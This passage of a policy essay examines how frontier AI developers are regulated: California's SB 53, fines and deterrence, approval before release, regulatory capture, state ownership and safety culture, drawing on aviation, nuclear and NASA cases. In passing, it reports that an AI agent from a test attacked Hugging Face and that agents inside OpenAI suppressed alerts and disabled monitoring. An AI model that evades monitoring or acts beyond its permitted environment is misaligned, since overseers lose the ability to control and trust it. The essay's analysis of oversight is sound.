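SB 53 also leaves developers to write most of their own obligations. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the watchdog had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". If the law punishes a company for breaking its promises, vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones.

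The state could write precise rules itself. Schuett and colleagues point out that such rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but adapt less well and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as regulators learn. California has adopted something like the principles, with little of the supervision. Its emergency services office reviews incident reports but has no power under SB 53 to reject a weak framework.

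### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

A regulator mostly relies on a developer to tell it which tests the developer ran, which it dropped and what its staff were worried about. At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Attorney General announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November, the state was still complaining that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and has published technical and independent reports on the attack.

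Developers, too, can be unaware of safety problems. Several state attorneys general wrote in a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. New York's reporting period starts earlier, once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but this also depends on monitoring. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation, which would close part of this gap.

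Outside auditors could check what a developer reports. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use third parties but does not require an audit. SB 1047, a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party safety auditors.

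A regulator can also get information from employees. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

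### Whether the fine is large enough

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule. Let $q$ be the chance that the regulator detects and proves the breach, $F$ the fine and $G$ the gain. The condition is

$$qF > G.$$

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, and its framework promises the extra month of testing from the first example, which costs it $50 million in lost sales. The table compares the largest fine for a single violation with the $50 million the developer would gain by skipping that testing.

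| Law | Maximum fine | Time the developer takes to earn it | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 11 minutes | None is enough |
| New York RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes | None is enough |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 3.3 per cent |

In California, skipping the tests would stop saving the developer money only if it committed more than 50 separate violations and was certain to be caught for all of them. SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.1 per cent of that damage, far below the fifth needed in the worked example. Victims can still sue under other laws, so the developer might have to pay more than the fine.

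The EU figure is more impressive, but it assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would rise to 33 per cent. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, so nobody yet knows how it will use that power.

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has cited 80 known incidents. The total would be $200,000 if each incident counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if a court found that OpenAI had misled a million users and counted each user as a violation.

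Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. A company that loses its gain as well as paying a fine will obey when

$$q(F + G) > G, \quad\text{or}\quad F > G\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Making a company surrender its profits from a breach is not enough to deter it unless detection is certain. If the state catches half of all breaches, it must also impose a fine larger than those profits. If it catches one in ten, the fine must be more than nine times the profits.

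A court order to change how a company tests its models may cost it far more than $1 million. Concern for its reputation also puts pressure on a developer, but that pressure depends on publicity, and under both state laws incident reports stay confidential and only anonymised totals are published. There are good security reasons for this confidentiality, but it removes some of the pressure. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack because the two companies announced it.

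### Approval before release

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The regulator no longer has to prove that the product is dangerous. This is the strongest form of regulation short of a ban. It changes the deterrence calculation because a developer can hardly hide a public release, so $q$ is close to 1, and the developer earns nothing from the model until the regulator approves it.

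The United States adopted this approach for medicines after a liquid form of a common drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. The liquid contained antifreeze, and the company that sold it had tested its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to object. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law extended the deadline to 180 days and required evidence that drugs worked.

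*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a similar system for frontier AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting a training run above some large threshold. To get it, the developer would describe the model, estimate how its abilities will develop and show that it has agreed security measures in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would verify the results and set conditions on the model's use.

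Permission before training matters because some harm happens before release. The agent that attacked Hugging Face came out of a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late. *Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties. A developer might secretly use an unapproved model internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of what makes a model safe to release, or reliable experiments for each item. A threshold based on computing power may also catch harmless models, and approval could slow American developers down. The gaps in testing seem the most serious problem, because an approval based on poor tests could give customers unwarranted confidence in the model.

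### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* supports its choice of the FAA by citing the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication. That figure excludes two crashes abroad that killed 346 people aboard an aircraft model the FAA had certified.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a software system called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover either plane.

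The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing pays their salaries. The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes what happened under this arrangement:

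- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to need simulator training.
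- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents never presented MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate. Boeing's reporting and the FAA's checking had both failed, and the rules were inadequate too, since the FAA maintained that the aircraft had complied with them. The penalty came last, in January 2021, when Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. About $244 million of that was a criminal fine, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines and victims' families.

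Delegation is hard to avoid when the company knows far more than the regulator, and the gap is probably wider in AI than in aviation, where engineers have decades of agreed standards. In one respect SB 53 delegates more than the FAA did, because the developer writes the framework, tests its own model and publishes the results without any official approving them.

### Regulatory capture

The FAA failed partly out of ignorance, but the House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. That looks more like regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

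In the classic explanation, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule is worth $5 billion to five companies and costs the public the same amount. Each company gains $1 billion, so it will spend heavily to get the rule. Each of 330 million Americans loses about $15, and few will find out. Stigler thought companies often most want protection from new competitors, which a licensing system can provide. His evidence included state weight limits on lorries, which tended to reflect the relative strength of farmers, who wanted heavier lorries, and railways, which competed with lorries.

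AI companies have influenced the laws that govern them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. New York had set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even the original $30 million maximum for a later violation was less than the $50 million gain in the example.

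There is less evidence that the big developers are using regulation to keep competitors out. Anthropic supported SB 53 while technology trade groups opposed it, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Both state laws also put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which an established company trying to keep out newcomers would not do. Approval regulation carries more risk of excluding competitors, because a large company can afford a long certification more easily than a small one. Stigler's theory is also rather hard to test here because it can explain either position. It would say that a developer opposing a law is trying to avoid regulation, and that one asking for a stronger law, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, is trying to burden its rivals. Either position might also be an honest opinion about safety.

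### Keeping a regulator independent

People who favour regulation reply that good design can reduce capture. One safeguard is funding that neither the industry nor its political allies can easily withdraw. New York will charge large developers the full cost of the office that enforces the RAISE Act, and a large developer that dislikes the office's decisions can't withhold its share and still operate there. Even with a secure budget, the office may struggle to hire people who understand the models, because it will have to compete with developers for them.

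Outside evaluators can supply some of that expertise. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the developer within the past year. Developers do not have to commission an audit, but having one may reduce their legal liability.

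Auditors may still be lenient if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy on polluting factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. This is strong evidence that how auditors are paid matters. The result may not transfer fully to AI, because a second auditor can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

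Resident inspectors would narrow the information gap further. An order Newsom issued days after signing the auditor laws raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers. Inspectors who work beside a company's staff every day may adopt the company's views, which is why the US nuclear regulator limits how long each inspector stays at one plant. An inspector at OpenAI could have asked, before the July tests began, whether anyone had confirmed that the environment was isolated. But if no one had, the inspector would have had no power under California's or New York's law to stop the tests.

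## Whether safety rules bind a body that the state owns

If the US government owned OpenAI and a federal regulator fined it for skipping safety tests, the money would move from one federal account to another. No private shareholder would lose anything, and nobody would believe a threat to close the laboratory. Fines and licences work by putting a company's profits at risk, so it is unclear how well they work on a body that only the state owns.

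The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted in a 1977 essay, *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, that it could. They suggested that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day operations in private hands. For decades the evidence came mostly from single cases. An often-cited one was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company that lost a series of lawsuits over the environmental effects of a dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

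### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two US environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 4,277 water utilities between 2010 and 2013, 89 per cent of them government-owned. Public and private facilities of each kind do much the same work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro also adjusted for size, past violations and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

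| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules in a year | 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of the air rules in a year | 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Breaches of drinking-water health standards | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29 per cent more | Yes |
| Any punitive action after an air breach | 1 per cent less likely | No |
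| A fine after an air breach | 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water breach | 3 per cent less likely | No |

The gaps are modest. In a typical year about 11 per cent of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. So the rules did bind public facilities, though somewhat less well than private ones. The gap in water testing is probably the most informative, because a utility may breach a health standard when its river is dirty, but failing to take samples is usually its managers' fault. For an AI developer the equivalent would be a safety test that nobody ran or an incident that nobody reported.

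Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by comparing the cost of obeying a rule with the cost of breaking it. They do this in words, but it goes easily into symbols. As before, $q$ is the chance of a fine and $F$ its size. Let $C$ be the direct cost of obeying, $k$ the extra trouble of finding the money, $r$ the chance of getting the fine overturned, and $L$ any other loss, such as customers who leave. A facility obeys when

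$$C + k < q(1-r)F + L.$$

A public manager has a higher $k$ because they must get the money from politicians or voters, while a company can often raise its prices. Public bodies also tend to have allies in the legislature, which raises $r$, and fewer competitors, which lowers $L$. So a public body has more reason than a company to break a rule, even if $C$ and $F$ are the same for both.

Suppose a set of safety tests costs $50 million, the fine for skipping them is $100 million, and the chance of a fine is 60 per cent. Leave out $k$ and $L$. A company with a 1 in 10 chance of escaping on appeal expects to pay $54 million, so it runs the tests. A state laboratory with an even chance of escaping expects to pay $30 million, so it doesn't. (The figures are invented.)

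The regulator has a similar calculation to make. Let $T$ be the damage from leaving a violation alone, and $P$ the cost of penalising it, in staff time and political trouble. If the penalty is likely to fail on appeal with chance $r$, penalising is worthwhile only when

$$(1-r)T > P.$$

Both $r$ and $P$ are higher when the offender is another part of government. The regulator may depend on that body's services or see its managers as colleagues, and the public it is supposed to protect pays any fine. Unlike regulatory capture, this requires no lobbying or bribery.

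The study can't prove that ownership causes the gaps. Public hospitals and utilities are sometimes providers of last resort and have harder jobs to do. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility in the federal air data, the gap in violations was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Konisky also warned against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

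A nationalised AI developer would probably be a federal body under a federal regulator, and there is little data on that combination. Only 15 of the power plants and 73 of the water utilities were federal. Federal facilities had more violations than private ones, but the results on penalties were mixed.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had three jobs: making nuclear weapons, encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protecting the public from their hazards. In an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that a single agency could not do all three. The Environmental Protection Agency, by contrast, doesn't run power plants or try to get more of them built.

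They do not portray the commission as careless. Its staff wrote rules that reflected the best science of the time. But everyone could see whether a reactor had been built, while its safety was a matter of judgement, and officials found it easy to assume that open safety questions would resolve themselves later.

In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was under review, the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before starting the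 reactor. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and offered it to the congressional committee that oversaw the commission only if the committee kept it confidential.

Congress responded with a law that made such reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The committee's staff also considered a separate regulator but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit good people for purely regulatory work. AI regulators also have difficulty recruiting good people today.

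A more serious case came in late 1970 and early 1971, when experiments in Idaho suggested that reactors' emergency cooling systems might not work. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. The commission had earlier diverted money from safety research on this type of reactor to the fast breeder, despite complaints from its own regulatory staff. It kept the Idaho results from the public and even from its congressional overseers while its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. It did issue stricter cooling requirements within months, though critics and some of its own laboratory scientists doubted they were adequate.

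According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it. The NRC took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work in January 1975. The rest of the old commission went to a second agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

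The episode shows how a regulator behaves when it badly wants the product to succeed. A government that owned an AI developer, or relied on one to beat a foreign rival, would also want the developer's product to succeed. The reactors in these disputes were private or experimental, so the episode is not direct evidence about state-owned power stations.

### Hanford and Rocky Flats

The 1974 reform left the weapons plants without an outside safety regulator. The government owned the plants and private contractors ran them. The Energy Department wrote the nuclear safety rules, supervised the contractors and needed the plutonium they produced.

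The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for more than four decades and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, some of which have leaked. In 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the clean-up would cost between $364 billion and $589 billion. Even the lower figure is several times what most AI developers could pay, which supports the earlier point that a state can absorb losses that would bankrupt a company. But the prospect of those losses did not make the state careful, perhaps because the officials who saved money on waste storage had left long before the state had to pay for the clean-up.

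Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. After a fire there in 1969, two scientists from outside the plant found plutonium in the surrounding area and told the public, according to the campaign group Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Energy Department had paid the plant's contractor, Rockwell, millions of dollars in performance bonuses over 14 years, although the department ranked Rocky Flats the most dangerously contaminated site in the weapons complex.

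On 6 June 1989 nearly 100 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant. Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* (1989) called it the start of the Justice Department's first criminal investigation of such a facility. NTI's *When the FBI Raided a U.S. Nuclear Facility* says the raid uncovered 62 pounds of plutonium in the ventilation systems. Plutonium work stopped that November and never resumed, and the clean-up lasted until October 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Cleanup Of Rocky Flats* (2006). Rockwell, the private contractor, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million, while prosecutors charged nobody at the Energy Department. One part of the government did eventually stop another, but the plant had been running since 1952.

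Contractors still run the weapons laboratories, so in principle the government has someone to fine, but it often hasn't collected. Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* reports that officials waived almost half of all proposed safety fines over a decade. One was a possible $412,000 fine after an explosion at Sandia National Laboratory in 2011 threw a worker off his feet. The government also relied heavily on the contractors' self-assessments when it set their profits. Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* adds that the Energy Department left contractors to handle most of the oversight of whistleblower protection.

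A nationalised AI developer might well be run by a contractor, because a contractor can pay researchers more than the civil service does. The arrangement at the weapons plants resembles the one at Boeing, where employees certified their own company's aircraft. But the Energy Department was the plants' owner and customer as well as their regulator, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration was not buying the planes Boeing built.

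### A safety board that can only advise

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons complex from outside the Energy Department. The board has about 110 staff for roughly 100 facilities, with resident inspectors at five of the ten sites. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board cannot make rules or impose penalties. It publishes recommendations, and the Secretary of Energy must answer them in writing.

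A board like this needs members, whom the president nominates. The board lost its quorum of three in January 2025. That October its acting chairman left, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that only one of the five seats was still filled. GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board would be unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings.

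In January 2026 the remaining member, Patricia Lee, wrote to Congress about the board's access to information. Lee (2026) acknowledged that the department had not formally refused any request. But a new nuclear safety order, due in December 2024, no longer had a completion date. Board staff had also tried for five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments. While they waited, officials conditionally approved an exemption from fire-safety requirements, although the officials' own experts had found no technical justification for one. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported that the board complained to Congress again in July. Energy Department officials had told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their day-to-day dealings with the board.

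None of this required a change in the law. If the state owned an AI developer, a president who found its safety board inconvenient could leave the board's seats empty.

### Reactors under a regulator that can close them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and can keep them shut, a power the safety board lacks. It has used this power on a federal owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In 1985 the TVA shut down all five of its operating reactors over safety problems, and it needed the NRC's agreement to restart them. The first did not run again until 1988. This is only one case, and the TVA sells electricity for its income, so it loses money when a reactor is closed, much as a private company would. A state AI laboratory funded by an annual budget might lose less from a stoppage.

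Private reactors provide better statistics. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of US commercial reactors were sold. The sellers were utilities whose prices regulators set roughly to cover their costs. The buyers sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same period at those the utilities kept.

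Hausman used four measures of safety: unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the reactors that were sold, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Those reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that the two improvements had the same cause. A reactor is cheap to run once built, so selling power at market prices made every day of operation very profitable and a safety problem that closed the plant very expensive. Utilities that could recover their costs through regulated prices had less to lose from a shutdown.

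The safety gains may be smaller than they first appeared. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect that was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. In their analysis, the sales did not clearly improve safety, but the feared decline did not appear either.

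The study compares owners with a weak profit motive to owners with a strong one. It isn't evidence that private ownership is safer than state ownership, because most of the sellers were shareholder-owned companies, like the buyers, and the NRC regulated both. It is relevant to nationalisation because in the Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model a stronger motive to cut costs does more harm, and here it apparently didn't. This is probably because the regulator could make owners lose profits after a safety failure. Hausman stresses that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, or at a plant about to close for good. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, which is the most important risk.

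### What changes when the hazard is an AI model

The political obstacles that Konisky and Teodoro describe should apply to AI with little change. A state laboratory's managers would still have to ask politicians for money, and its regulator would hesitate to fine taxpayers. The obstacles could be larger, since the armed forces and intelligence agencies might come to depend on the laboratory's models. Secrecy would make them worse. Much of the work at Rocky Flats was classified, and state health officials got better access to its secret areas only after the raid.

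AI differs from drinking water and nuclear power most in how hard it is to measure compliance. A water inspector can test for a known contaminant against a legal limit. The NRC can count emergency shutdowns, which fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. Konisky and Teodoro assume in their theory that the regulator knows who has broken the rules, but nobody knows that about frontier models. This weakens the regulation of private developers too. But when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was with the 1956 reactor, the side with more political influence tends to prevail, and a state laboratory would usually have more than its regulator. If so, the gap between public and private compliance could be wider in AI than in drinking water, though that is a guess.

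The guess would also be hard to check with data. Environmental regulators had thousands of similar facilities to compare, in industries where the technology changed slowly. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and full nationalisation might leave one.

Existing AI laws would do little to fill the gap. The heaviest duties in California's and New York's laws depend on a developer's revenue, so they would not apply to a government department that sold nothing. A state also cannot regulate a federal body unless Congress agrees. Some federal rules have similar gaps. The Cato Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission can fine companies heavily for data breaches, while federal agencies have lost huge amounts of sensitive data with few career consequences for those responsible. CAISI, the federal testing body, cannot stop a release and belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main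 purpose is to promote American business. To bind a nationalised developer, Congress would have to write rules that cover it and give the power to halt its work to an agency that neither owns the laboratory nor needs its models.

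## How ownership affects safety culture

An agency with the power to halt a laboratory's work can use that power only if it learns that something is wrong, and the laboratory's own staff usually know first. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether staff report hazards and whether managers act on those reports.

It can be split into four steps: someone notices a hazard, someone reports it, managers listen, and the work stops. Let $n$, $r$, $h$ and $s$ be the chances that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have. The laboratory then stops in time with probability

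$$n \times r \times h \times s.$$

If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has only a 41 per cent chance. The chain is also no more likely to succeed than its weakest step. If only one engineer in ten dares to report a hazard, the laboratory's chance of success is at most 10 per cent, however observant its engineers are.

### The four steps under different owners

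The table compares typical cases. (A company can be both listed and regulated. Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 and is subject to SB 53, is both.)

| Step | Listed company with few safety rules | Regulated company | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Pays for the best specialists, but may rush their tests | Must also run whatever tests the rules require | Depends less on sales, but secrecy may hide one team's results from another |
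| Reporting | Staff may lose money or their jobs | Staff may have legal protection and an outside body to tell | Staff have no shares to lose, but may need a security clearance to keep working |
| Being heard | Managers answer to investors | Managers also risk a penalty if they ignore a warning | Managers answer to politicians, who may have promised a date |
| Stopping | Managers decide, and may lose customers to a rival | A regulator may be able to order it | Depends on who has the authority, and whether they also have to meet the schedule |

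Employees paid partly in shares have, on a smaller scale, the owner's financial incentive to neglect harm to other people. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares, and reporting a hazard would delay a product and lower the share price by 5 per cent. Reporting it would cost the engineer $100,000. If staying silent carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that makes the shares worthless, the engineer's expected loss from silence is $20,000. An engineer who cared only about money would therefore say nothing, even if the accident would do billions of dollars of damage to other people. A civil servant on a fixed salary doesn't face this trade-off.

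Companies can also use shares to discourage former staff from speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law would have given him little help.

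On paper, American law protects government whistleblowers better than private ones. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. A patchwork of laws covers private employees, and most of these laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so an AI researcher at one might be safer alleging that the company misled investors about a model than alleging that the model was dangerous. California's SB 53 covers dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic ones, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

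A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would extend the whistleblower standard for civil servants to AI companies, including their contractors and former staff. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it passed, state ownership would lose most of its legal advantage in protecting people who report problems.

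Even a good law against retaliation is hard to use, because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

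### NASA's two shuttle accidents

NASA had no shareholders, and its staff were on government salaries, but it still lost two shuttles after engineers had raised concerns about the problem that destroyed each one.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stop rubber seals in the booster rockets from closing properly. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). A joint in one of the boosters failed, and all seven people aboard died.

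The presidential commission on the Challenger disaster found that the officials who made the final decision hadn't known about the engineers' objection. Nobody had asked NASA's safety staff to join the discussion. NASA was also trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Challenger was therefore partly the failure of a private company under pressure from a state customer.

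In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the damage, but managers cancelled the request. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. NASA was trying to deliver part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date.

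The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives schedule pressure a smaller role. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argues that NASA gradually came to accept damaged seals because shuttles kept returning safely with them. If Vaughan is right, removing a deadline would not have been enough, because the managers sincerely believed the risk was acceptable. AI developers could easily make the same mistake after a run of releases that went fairly well.

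### The US Navy's reactors

The Columbia board compared NASA with the programme that builds and oversees reactors for the US Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. By then the programme had operated for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, an engineer, ran it from 1949 to 1982. Since then, the director's normal term has been eight years, twice as long as a president's.

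The director is responsible for the reactors' technical standards and can refuse to let a ship run its reactor. Representatives at shipyards and laboratories report to the director's headquarters, so a local manager can't easily block bad news. The board also noted that the programme's leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and that managers are expected to find the weaknesses themselves if nobody dissents. The programme had trained more than 5,000 of its people on the lessons of Challenger. At NASA, by contrast, the shuttle programme's managers controlled the schedule, the budget and the exemptions from technical rules.

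The US naval reactor programme is the best example for people who think the state could run a frontier AI developer safely. It also complicates the earlier finding that states are bad at regulating themselves, because its reported safety record is good even though civilian regulators can only advise on naval reactors and cannot close them. But the programme is secretive, so outsiders rely heavily on its own account of that record. The record also covers only the reactors, so it leaves out the loss of the nuclear submarine Thresher, which sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe failed.

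The Navy's methods may be hard to copy in AI. Its engineers prefer proven designs, change them slowly and know what makes a reactor safe. A frontier AI developer changes its product every few months and can't yet say what would make the next model safe.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note about it, but a supervisor didn't record the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek heard this account from others, so it isn't firm evidence.

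Secrecy then made the damage worse. The military did not warn the city's doctors, who identified anthrax only after a pathologist examined a victim on 10 April. Antibiotics work much better when given early. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police removed hospital records, though two pathologists hid some of their notes and tissue samples. Other laboratories had no official account of the accident to learn from for thirteen years, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

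The state owned all three programmes, so ownership can't explain why their records differ. NASA and the Navy differed most clearly in whether the person who could stop the work was also under pressure to finish it. The Navy and Sverdlovsk programmes were both very secretive, so secrecy doesn't distinguish them. A secret programme can be safe if its internal checks are good, but if they fail, there may be nobody outside to notice. These three famous cases were chosen with hindsight, so they show what can happen under state ownership but not how often.

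### Dissent at AI companies in 2026

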